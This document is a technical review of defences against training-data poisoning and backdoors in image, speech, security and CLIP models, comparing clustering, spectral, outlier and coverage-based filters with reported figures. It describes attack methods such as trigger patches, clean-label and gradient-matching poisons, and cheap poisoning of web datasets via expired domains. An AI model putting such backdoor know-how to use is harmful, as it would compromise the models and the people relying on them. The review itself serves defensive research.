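*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that splits each class in two by the poisoned model's final-layer activations. The method compresses each sample's activations to ten numbers, then splits the samples with k-means. On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly.

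K-means splits every class into two groups, even a clean one. In the clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined, the smaller group held between 30% and 47% of the samples, so always deleting it would discard much of the clean data. In their most reliable test, they train a new model without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. The new model's predictions matched at most 5% of the group's labels when the group was poisoned and at least 57% when it was clean.

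Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of features but score each sample separately. If R(xᵢ) is the representation of sample i, R̄ is the average for its class and v is the direction in which the class varies most, the score is

((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring samples in each class and retrains the model. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that this works because the model learns to rely on the trigger, which aligns the poisoned samples' representations with one another. If the poisoned samples are far enough from the clean ones on average, v points roughly from one group to the other.

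How far apart the groups need to be depends on how scarce the poison is. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and suppose that neither group has a standard deviation above σ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups almost completely if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires a distance of about 11σ when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ when 1% is. The proof holds even if the poisoned samples are as widely spread as the clean ones, so they need not form a tight cluster.

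The method removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples from every class, since the developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned images in one class of CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, at least 3,500 of which are clean. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst run shown, 57 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

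Some defences still use the method, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), but some attacks, such as the one in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), leave little separation to detect.

### A clap in a spoken command

A defence can also use features that the attacker's labels never influenced. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, presented at a speech-recognition workshop in 2023, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues take this approach for models that recognise short spoken commands. The attacker mixes a sound, such as a clap, into 10% of the recordings in one class and relabels them as another class. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time.

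The filter has three steps:

1. Train a network to represent the recordings without using their labels, by a method called DINO (distillation with no labels).
2. Sort the representations into clusters with k-means and linear discriminant analysis, a technique that finds the directions along which groups differ most.
3. In each cluster, keep the recordings that have the most common label and discard the rest.

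A recording of "stop" with a quiet clap and the label "go" still sounds mostly like "stop", so it should land among clean recordings of "stop", where its label is in the minority. The filter therefore finds the poison by its wrong label. In this space the poisoned recordings are probably no closer to one another than clean recordings of the same word, so a diversity filter would remove both at about the same rate.

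As the number of clusters rises from 12 to 10,000, the filter removes a smaller share of both the clean data and the poison. Small clusters tend to contain a single kind of recording, so fewer clean samples end up in the minority. But a few poisoned recordings can form the majority in a small cluster, and the filter then keeps them. With one cluster per recording, the filter would remove nothing.

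The filter worked very well against some sounds and failed against others.

| Trigger | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap, 10% volume | 99.72% | 5.50% | 99.75% → 0.25% |
| Whistle, 10% volume | 99.82% | 5.72% | 99.02% → 1.23% |
| Music, 10% volume | 98.61% | 5.71% | 98.28% → 20.83% |
| Bark, 10% volume | 97.56% | 7.98% | 99.75% → 22.06% |
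| Clap, 50% volume | 0.02% | 5.83% | 100% → 99.51% |

The filter fails on the loud clap, probably because the clap dominates the representation and the poisoned recordings cluster by it rather than by the spoken word. These recordings all have the attacker's label, so that label is the most common in their cluster and the filter keeps every one. A greedy threshold would suit this case much better.

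If the developer assumes that only one class is poisoned and filters only that class, the loss of clean data usually falls below 0.5%. However, in one test with a quiet clap, the attack then succeeded 97.53% of the time, compared with 0.25% when the filter covered all classes. In that test the filter removed 1.47% of the clean data, close to the 1.39% it removed from a dataset with no poison, which suggests that the defence filtered the wrong class.

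### How many recordings the attack needs

Thebaud and colleagues also measured how many poisoned samples must survive filtering for the attack to work. They used a filter they call an oracle, which is given the poison labels and removes all but a set number of the poisoned samples. They varied that number in powers of two from 1 to 8,192 and trained a classifier on the remaining data each time. This separates the effect of the surviving poison from the effect of losing clean data, which are hard to tell apart with an ordinary filter because it removes clean samples too.

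A few dozen surviving poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack success rate. Clean accuracy stayed at about 94.7% throughout. The researchers repeated the training ten times with 99.0% of the poison removed, which left 54 poisoned recordings. The attack success rate had a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points across those runs, so chance differences in training and in which recordings survived had a moderate effect.

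The music and bark results fit this pattern. In both cases the filter removed over 97% of the poison, but the attack still worked about a fifth of the time. The number of poisoned samples left matters more than the percentage removed, much as attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of dataset size.

### Network traffic and malware

Security classifiers, which separate malicious network traffic or programs from benign ones, often use tables of measurements instead of images or sound. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against clean-label attacks on these classifiers. The attacker sets a few influential measurements, or features, to particular values in some benign samples. The model learns to treat those values as a sign of harmless activity,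 and the attacker can then add them to malware.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, do badly here. In a later version of the paper, Severi and colleagues tried spectral signatures on a small neural network trained on data with 714 poisoned samples, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Removing 1,000 samples caught an average of 4.8 poisoned ones, whereas removing 1,000 at random would catch about 5. Activation clustering flagged groups of 20 to 100 samples and never identified the poison. The researchers suspect that small networks like this one do not form the well-separated features found in image models.

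Their own defence looks for clusters in the input features:

1. Fit a decision tree to the data and keep only the features that matter most to it: 4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 out of about 2,300 for programs.
2. Group the samples labelled benign by density, using an algorithm called OPTICS, which chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malicious samples.
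4. Measure the model's average loss on every other cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, train again, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are in.
5. Treat the remaining clusters as suspicious.

A trigger has little effect unless it uses influential features, and the poisoned samples cluster in those features because they share the trigger's values. The samples may differ in all their other features, so a distance computed over all 1,100 could easily miss the cluster.

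The loss then helps tell a poisoned cluster from a clean one. In one example with about 700 clusters, a model trained on the largest cluster had a high loss on the poisoned one. Adding other clusters to the training set hardly reduced that loss, which fell substantially only when the model trained on the poisoned cluster itself.

The developer can discard the suspicious clusters or patch them. Patching overwrites each sample's most important features with values from the accepted data, to try to destroy the trigger while keeping the rest of the sample. Severi and colleagues compared the two options on CTU-13, a network traffic dataset that includes the Neris botnet, and on a tenth of EMBER, a collection of 600,000 labelled Windows programs. Both tests below used classifiers built from many decision trees.

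| Dataset and poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | After discarding | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13, 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CTU-13, 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% |
| CTU-13, 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| EMBER, 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| EMBER, 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| EMBER, 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |
| EMBER, 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | not reported |

Discarding reduced attack success by up to about 90 percentage points. Patching worked fairly well on network traffic but hardly at all on programs, where attack success was sometimes higher than with no defence. Each EMBER figure averages only a few runs, so small differences there may be noise.

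The researchers measured the effect of losing clean data by the final model's performance instead of by counting lost samples. Because the largest cluster alone usually holds at least half of the training set, a fifth of the clusters does not contain a fifth of the data. On CTU-13, discarding gave F1 scores of 86% to 97%, and patching gave 91% to 95%. F1 combines the share of malicious samples that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On EMBER, the model flagged about 2.1% of benign programs as malicious after discarding and about 1.65% after patching. This difference matters to a security company because each false alarm can interrupt a customer's work.

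A neural network did much worse. With the same 80% rule on CTU-13, its F1 score was between 46% and 65%, and 11% to 32% of the poison remained in the accepted data. So although the defence can be applied to any type of classifier, its good results come mainly from classifiers built on decision trees.

A milder rule discards only clusters whose loss drops unusually sharply once the model trains on them. On CTU-13, the rule kept F1 at about 97%, but the attack still succeeded 30% to 53% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.5% and above. On EMBER, it worked slightly better than the 80% rule, with attack success of 6% to 7%.

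The number of survivors again depends on how the attacker builds the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the 80% rule with decision trees left 2.7% of the 714 poisoned samples, or about 19, and attack success was 6.5%. At the same poisoning rate, about half the poison survived when the attacker used a stealthier trigger, which a statistical model generates to resemble ordinary traffic. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 65% of about 7,150 samples with this trigger survived, or roughly 4,700. Severi and colleagues point out that the stealthier trigger is also less effective.

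An attacker who knows about the defence could use less influential features, or split the poison among several triggers so that it falls into many clusters. Severi and colleagues argue that both changes would weaken the backdoor. This is plausible, but they did not test either change.

### When 3% of the poison is enough

An image experiment shows most clearly the danger of leaving a small amount of poison behind. In *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a three-by-three-pixel patch. As in the speech study, they trained a network to represent the samples without using labels. Their method, SimCLR, teaches the network to give two altered versions of the same image similar representations, so a patched truck should stay close to other trucks.

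The filter discards an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours, where the number of neighbours is half the number of images in a class. It removed 96.8% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones. That left 32 poisoned images and cut the poisoning rate from 2% to about 0.07%, but the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that even 50 poisoned images can be enough for an attack on this dataset to succeed on more than 90% of triggered inputs.

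To counter the poisoned images that survive filtering, the developer returns some of the discarded images to the training set with new labels. For example, a patched image labelled "bird" is relabelled "truck" if its neighbours indicate that class strongly enough. The model then trains on patched images with correct labels, which weakens the link between patch and target. Adding this step reduced attack success to 4.2%, with clean accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 94.2% with no defence. Relabelling without filtering left attack success at 79.8%, so the defence needed both steps.

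The filter's performance depended heavily on the representation. When the researchers replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, the filter kept only 22% of the clean data and clean accuracy dropped to 51%.

The 32 poisoned samples left here did far more harm than the 57 left in Tran and colleagues' worst run. The two experiments used different triggers and training methods, and Tran and colleagues' trigger was weak to begin with, succeeding only 74.2% of the time with all 250 poisoned images present. The number of poisoned samples that can safely remain varies, even for one dataset. A developer who wants a safety margin should plan for a strong trigger, which on this evidence means leaving fewer than a few dozen poisoned samples.

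### What a few verified samples can add

According to *SAGE*, defences that use no verified samples tend to discard too much clean data. Its own method starts from a few training images that an expert has confirmed to be clean or poisoned. The default for CIFAR-10 is 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset represents all the images, and each remaining image i gets the score

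ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)

where j runs over the verified images, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between images i and j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The number τ controls how much the closest images dominate. The defence removes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons and 0.5 to all twenty clean images. With τ = 13, its score is 0.83 and the defence removes it. With τ = 3.5, its score is 0.22 and the defence keeps it. The paper reports τ values of roughly 13 and 3.5 for what appear to be the same settings, so it is unclear how similar to a known poison an image must be for the defence to remove it.

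The researchers tested the method on attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image without any trigger. In one such attack, gradient matching, the attacker planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over 20 poisoned datasets at a medium strength of image alteration.

| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
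| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC does roughly the opposite of a diversity filter, because it drops samples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. It removed 40% of the data but only 12% of the poison, so the poisoned share of the training set went up. The criticism of discarding too much data clearly applies to EPIC but not to deep k-NN, which compares each image's label with those of its neighbours, needs no verified samples and removed the fewest images.

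The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, which should barely affect clean accuracy, yet accuracy was almost five points lower than with no defence. The researchers may have trained the defended and undefended models differently, in which case some of the drop from 95% may have nothing to do with filtering. The removal counts do not have this problem, and SAGE has a large lead on them.

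SAGE was less successful against clean-label backdoors. Four attacks, each poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, succeeded 90–94% of the time without a defence. SAGE reduced this to 13–46%, with clean accuracy of 93–95%. A competing defence, FLARE, reduced attack success to 5–10%, but clean accuracy fell to 46–55%, which would be too low for most purposes.

When the researchers drew the verified clean images at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, the number of clean images lost rose from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

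Finding the first two poisoned images may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of the poison, the inspector must check about 1,400 images on average to find two examples. A slower forensic examination might catch more, and a developer already investigating an attack may already have examples.

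A defender can use two verified poisoned samples to find the rest only if the rest resemble them. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned samples more diverse, which would somewhat weaken each one, and they leave tests of such attacks to future work.

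## Image-text and contrastive training, where poisoned samples can sit in sparse regions

Contrastive training doesn't use class labels. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* defines it as building an embedding in which similar objects lie close together. In SimCLR, the similar objects are two altered versions of the same photograph, while in CLIP, whose embeddings SemDeDup uses, they are a photograph and its caption. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption while lowering it for mismatched pairs. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class and picks the class whose text is closest.

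An attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP by putting a trigger on some images and giving them captions about the target. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes the image network as learning a shortcut that moves any picture with the trigger towards the target caption, whatever else the picture shows. The most direct study of where poisoned images sit in the poisoned model's embeddings found them in sparse neighbourhoods, rather than in dense clusters that a diversity filter could thin out.

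### Outlier scores for image-caption pairs

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Huang, Erfani and colleagues used CC3M, a collection of about three million image-caption pairs from the web. An attacker can compromise CLIP by poisoning as little as 0.01% of its training data, or about 300 pairs in a set of this size. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker could gain control of that share of a web-scale dataset for as little as $10 by buying expired web domains.

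Huang and colleagues tested eight attack variants, including a patch, a blended-in pattern and a clean-label attack. They report that detection methods designed for supervised learning can fail on CLIP, while methods that detect local outliers are fast and highly accurate. Cleaning a dataset the size of CC3M takes less than 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs.

The simplest of these outlier scores is SLOF, the simplified local outlier factor. Write D(q) for the distance from a sample q to its k-th nearest neighbour. For each of q's k nearest neighbours o, divide D(q) by D(o), then average the k results:

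SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ D(q)/D(o)

A score near 1 means that q is about as crowded as the samples around it. With k = 2 and the four samples from the first section, D is 9 from its second-nearest neighbour. Its two nearest neighbours, C and B, are 4 and 3 from theirs, so D scores (9/4 + 9/3)/2, or about 2.6. A and C each score 1.17, and B scores 0.75.

Huang and colleagues favour a refinement called dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO, which raises each ratio to a power before averaging:

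DAO(q) = (1/k) Σₒ (D(q)/D(o))^d(o)

Here d(o) is an estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around o. The power turns a ratio of distances into a ratio of densities. In d dimensions, if the distance from o to its kth nearest neighbour is half that for q, the data around o are 2^d times as dense as around q. A distance ratio of 1.2 becomes a score of 1.44 in two dimensions and 38 in twenty. DAO can therefore pick out samples that are only slightly farther from their neighbours than usual, if the dimension estimate is good.

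### Sparse compared with what?

SLOF and DAO are relative scores, so multiplying every distance by ten would leave them unchanged. A diversity filter uses the distances themselves, so a high DAO score alone isn't enough to predict whether the filter will keep a sample.

Suppose a poisoned image is 0.3 from its k-th neighbour, while each of its clean neighbours is 0.1 from its own, so the poisoned image has a SLOF of 3. A clean image in a sparse region might have a k-th-neighbour distance of 0.5, the same as its neighbours, and a SLOF of 1. A filter that drops images with a k-th-neighbour distance below 0.2 keeps both images but drops the poisoned image's clean neighbours, which makes the poison a larger share of that region. With a cut-off of 0.4, the filter drops the poisoned image too.

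If a poisoned sample's SLOF is above 1, at least one of its neighbours is more crowded than it is. A filter that drops the most crowded samples first will remove that neighbour before the poisoned sample, whatever the cut-off. Farthest-first selection would also tend to pick an isolated poisoned sample early. To remove this kind of poison, a developer has to discard the outliers that a diversity filter is designed to keep.

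The evidence that poisoned pairs are far from everything in absolute terms is weaker. Huang and colleagues illustrate the claim with a two-dimensional map of the neighbourhoods of one poisoned and one clean image (k = 16), against a background of randomly chosen samples. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps neighbours together but distorts distances.

The score also depends on k and on the pool of samples the software searches for neighbours. Suppose 300 poisoned images do form one tight cluster. The table shows how many of them the pool would contain in three cases.

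| Where the neighbours come from | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in the pool | How the poison looks with k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3 million pairs | 0.01% | 300 | Crowded, SLOF near 1 |
| A random batch of 2,048 | 0.01% | 0.2 on average | Isolated, high SLOF |
| A random batch of 2,048 | 1% | 20 on average | Usually crowded |

In the second case, a poisoned image is rarely compared with another one, so nearly all its neighbours are clean and it appears as an outlier. In the third, it is usually compared with more than 16 other poisoned images, and the detector needs a larger k to include clean neighbours. A tight cluster can therefore appear as a set of outliers when each comparison uses only a small part of the data.

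Huang and colleagues found an accidental backdoor in CC3M, which suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. The dataset contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. From these they recovered a trigger pattern that worked on their own CLIP model, and they found the same backdoor in a public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. But if the detector searched the whole dataset, hundreds of similar pictures should be each other's nearest neighbours and have scores near 1. Their high scores make more sense if the detector compared each picture with a small sample, or if training had somehow spread the pictures out. If the first explanation is right, a diversity filter run over all of CC3M could still thin this group.

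Placeholder images raise the same puzzle. Huang writes on the project's web page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, that the detector also flags images that replaced expired web content but kept the old captions. SemDeDup found such placeholders in LAION-440M because the dataset contained hundreds of thousands of near-copies.

Removing the highest-scoring 10% of CC3M would discard about 300,000 pairs to get rid of 300 poisoned ones. If many of the 300,000 are mismatched pairs like these, the model loses little. But an outlier detector may also remove unusual but correct pairs, which would be a real loss.

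### Dense poison in image-only training

Contrastive training on images alone has given the opposite result. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and measured the average distance between pairs of images in the resulting feature space. On a normalised scale, this average was 0.0 for the triggered images and at least 0.56 for each clean class. The zero presumably marks the smallest average in the comparison, since the triggered images are unlikely to have all had identical features.

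The researchers then used DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups samples in dense regions, to find the tightest clusters. They deleted these clusters and retrained the model. The minimum cluster size made a large difference.

| Poisoning rate | Minimum cluster size | Poison removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | about 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% |
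| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | about 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | about 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | about 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% |

As with the speech commands, a few dozen surviving samples were enough for a working backdoor. The smaller cluster size reduced attack success to below 20%, but it also removed roughly 5,000 clean images. OPTICS, the algorithm that Severi and colleagues used on network traffic, removed 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate and no clean images. It took an hour and a half, while DBSCAN took about ten seconds.

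Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, turned this density into a defence that works during training. DIFT (density-based identification and fine-tuning) looks for unusually dense embeddings in the encoder that is being trained on the poisoned images. An encoder is the part of the model that computes embeddings. The defence has five steps:

1. After each pass through the data, embed every training image with the current encoder and select those with the smallest distance to their k-th neighbour.
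2. Compare these candidates with ten trusted clean images per class, and keep the candidates that are far from every class.
3. Repeat after later passes, keeping only images selected every time, until the set stops changing.
4. Add images whose embeddings resemble the selected ones, to catch members at the edge of the cluster.
5. Fine-tune the encoder to push the selected images apart, then resume training without them.

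Step 2 is included because clean images can also be crowded. Together, the first two steps describe a tight cluster far from the clean data, the arrangement a greedy threshold handles best.

The paper calls this detection early, but its plot of how the selection settles covers passes 100 to 140, when the encoder has already learned the trigger. In a test on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, attack success was still 86.4% without the fine-tuning step.

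Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on three contrastive methods, SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, with 1% of the images poisoned. The attack below, CTRL, strengthens particular frequencies in an image, which changes the whole picture. The ranges cover the three training methods. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with DIFT | Accuracy lost, in points |
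|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–99.0% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.9–96.2% | 0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1–67.1% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 |

In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, DBSCAN followed by retraining left attack success at 47% to 52%.

Zhu and colleagues also give a proof that poisoned embeddings must cluster, but it adds little to these measurements. The proof assumes that the trigger brings any two images closer together by a factor C, and its bound tightens as C grows. But adding the same pattern to two images does not change the difference between them, so C is 1. The bound then no longer depends on the poisoning rate and gives no reason to expect clustering.

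### Why CLIP and SimCLR seem to disagree

Zhu and colleagues' attacker puts the trigger only on images from the target class, so the poisoned images resemble each other even without the trigger. An attacker on CLIP, by contrast, can use any picture, because the caption supplies the target. The training objectives also differ. SimCLR has to match two altered versions of one image, and a trigger that survives the alterations is an easy feature to match on. A model that relies on the trigger will give all triggered images similar embeddings. CLIP has to match each picture to its caption, so its embeddings may preserve more of the picture's other content.

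The poisoned share of the data is also up to 100 times larger in CIFAR-10 (1%) than in CC3M (as little as 0.01%), although the number of poisoned samples is similar (500 and about 300).

Both results may even come from the same arrangement of poison. A few hundred poisoned images might lie within 0.05 of one another and 0.5 from all clean data. In a search of the full dataset, each has its k-th neighbour within 0.05, and DIFT's first step selects it as dense. In a small random batch that contains no other poison, its k-th neighbour is at least 0.5 away. If the clean images around it are 0.3 from their own k-th neighbours, its SLOF is at least 1.67 and it counts as an outlier. A diversity filter would remove nearly all of this poison if it searched the full dataset, but keep it if it searched batch by batch. Telling whether CLIP's poison is arranged like this would require scoring one poisoned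 model both ways.

### EPIC and poison that stands alone

For some attacks, the argument that poisoned samples are isolated doesn't depend on batch size. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, the defence that removed 40% of the data in the comparison with SAGE. EPIC was developed mainly against triggerless attacks on one chosen photograph, such as gradient matching.

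In gradient matching, the attacker chooses a target photograph and slightly alters 500 CIFAR-10 images until their average gradient resembles the one the photograph would produce if it had the wrong label. Training on these images teaches the model to give the photograph that wrong label, even though the photograph is not in the training set.

Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of the poisoned images to find the smallest set that made the attack succeed. When they trained a network from scratch, the attack needed only about 8% of the images (40 of 500). When they trained just the last layer of an existing network, it needed about 90%, because the attacker then has a much lower-dimensional gradient to match.

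During training, the gradients of these effective poisons moved closer to the target's gradient but became very different from one another. Both can happen in a hub-and-spokes arrangement. Suppose 40 gradients each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the target's gradient, and their remaining parts are unrelated. Any two of them have a similarity of only 0.09, but their sum has length 12 along the target direction and only about 6 in other directions, so its similarity to the target's gradient is about 0.89. Together, the 40 images produce nearly the gradient the attacker wants, but a diversity filter that measured distance between gradients would keep all of them because they are far from each other.

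EPIC removes such images as follows:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are samples picked so that the total gradient distance from all samples to their nearest medoid is small. The medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, depending on the setting.
3. Assign every sample to its nearest medoid, and drop each medoid that has no other sample assigned to it.
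4. Continue training on the rest, and repeat steps 2 and 3 every few passes.

To save time, EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's input. Its second step resembles coreset selection. Farthest-first selection aims to minimise the largest distance from any sample to its nearest chosen sample, while EPIC aims to minimise the total of these distances. A coreset would keep an isolated medoid because nothing else represents its part of the space, but EPIC discards it.

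| Attack | What the developer trains | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Existing network, all layers | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

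Of the attacks in the table, EPIC worked least well against Sleeper Agent, the only backdoor. Bullseye Polytope places poisoned images around the chosen photograph in a network's feature space.

Yang and colleagues found that about 40 of the 500 images cause the damage. This may explain why EPIC worked in the SAGE comparison after removing only 60 poisoned images, as long as most of those 40 were among the 60.

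Later studies have mainly questioned how much the method reduces accuracy. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) tested EPIC when the developer trains a last layer on only 500 images, 50 from each class. No attack succeeded, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% at the two milder settings, and to between 16% and 33% at the strictest. The researchers attributed the difference from the original results to the size of the training set, since Yang and colleagues had used all 50,000 images for this step. With only 50 images in a class, many clean images probably have no close neighbour, so EPIC deletes them as if they were poison.

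*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), by EPIC's three inventors, proposes adding noise to the images instead of deleting any. In its comparison, EPIC's middle setting left attack success at 9.1% and accuracy at 86.2%. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) reports even weaker results, with EPIC reducing the success of the Bullseye Polytope attack only from 46% to 42%. This is only weak evidence against EPIC, because Branch and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and their bibliography lists an unrelated paper on caching as the source for EPIC, which makes it hard to know which version they ran.

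An attacker who knows about EPIC could try to make the effective poisons cluster in gradient space. Yang and colleagues expect this to take a lot of resources and to weaken the attack. Adding a diversity filter to EPIC might not catch these poisons, because images with similar gradients can still be far apart in the embedding the filter uses.

### One dataset in two spaces

This small example shows how the outcome can depend on which model's embedding space is used. The training set below contains six clean images and three patched images labelled "bird". The pretrained model places each patched image near images with similar content, shifted slightly by the unfamiliar patch, while the poisoned model places all three together. For simplicity, the clean images have the same coordinates in both spaces.

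| Image | Pretrained embedding | Nearest neighbour | Poisoned model's features | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two frogs | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 |
| Two trucks | (10, 0), (11, 0) | 1 | (10, 0), (11, 0) | 1 |
| Two ships | (0, 10), (1, 10) | 1 | (0, 10), (1, 10) | 1 |
| Patched frog | (0, 3) | 3 | (20, 20) | 0.2 |
| Patched truck | (10, 3) | 3 | (20.2, 20) | 0.2 |
| Patched ship | (0, 13) | 3 | (20, 20.2) | 0.2 |

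Greedy selection in table order with a distance threshold of 2 keeps one clean frog, one clean truck and one clean ship in either space. In the pretrained embedding it also keeps all three patched images, which raises the poisoning rate from 33% to 50%. In the poisoned model's features it keeps only one patched image, and the rate falls to 25%. A threshold of 0.5 works better in the poisoned model's features, where it keeps all six clean images and one patched image, but it removes nothing in the pretrained embedding.

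Yang and colleagues found that effective gradient-matching poisons were isolated in gradient space, but *Have You Poisoned My Data?* found that poisons from the same attack tend to cluster when a pretrained network describes each image by the mean and variance of its features at several layers. The two studies used different poisoned images, because they trained their models differently and allowed different amounts of alteration. In the second space, the poison also overlapped almost exactly with clean images of the class that the attacker was imitating, so a diversity filter would thin the two together. The defence in that study removes any image that is closer to another class's average than to its own. This lowered the success rate of gradient matching to 3.3% and left accuracy at 89.4%.

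Poisoned inputs can mix with clean ones in one of a model's representations and cluster in another. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP classifiers whose encoders stay fixed while an attacker tampers with the learned text prompts. Each image produces a meta-token, a set of numbers that adjusts the prompt. Poisoned and clean inputs overlap substantially in the image embeddings, but the poisoned inputs' meta-tokens form tight clusters. These inputs were test images given to a finished model, so the result suggests that a filter for training data could use meta-tokens, but it doesn't test one.

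Meta-tokens like these, and the SimCLR features in which poison was so dense, exist only after a model has learned the backdoor. A developer who deduplicates a dataset before training has only raw inputs and pretrained embeddings. To filter using the poisoned model's features, the developer has to train on the poison first, then either start again on the filtered data, which can nearly double the computation required, or repair the model partway through training, as DIFT does.

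## Coverage-based selection tested on poisoned image data

A direct test of a diversity filter would plant a backdoor as one tight cluster of images, filter the data by neighbour distance, and report attack success and clean accuracy. Literature searches found no such experiment. DIFT comes close, but it also relies on trusted images and repairs the encoder partway through training, so its results don't isolate the effect of the distance rule. The evidence for image classifiers is therefore indirect, and comes from tests of coreset methods on poisoned data and from attacks that spread their poison out.

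### K-center greedy on poisoned CIFAR-10

The closest thing to a direct test is a short appendix in a 2026 ICML paper by Zhao and Wressnegger. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) with Blend, an attack that mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into each image and changes its label. They selected coresets of several sizes with k-center greedy, the farthest-first method that Sener and Savarese used, and trained a ResNet18 image classifier on them, with five trials per size.

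They judged the method unfit for the purpose. They report the results only in a chart and assess k-center greedy together with two unrelated selection rules, saying that the three variously gave unstable results, kept enough poison for a high attack success rate, or greatly reduced clean accuracy. They object to k-center greedy specifically because full coverage tends to bring poisoned images into the coreset.

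The paper doesn't state which space k-center greedy measured distance in, which could change the result. A Blend image here is 90% original picture and 10% Hello Kitty. Subtracting one poisoned image from another cancels the Hello Kitty and leaves 90% of the original difference. In raw pixels, the poisoned images are therefore almost as far apart as they were before the attack, and there is no tight cluster to thin. They may be much closer together in the poisoned model's features.

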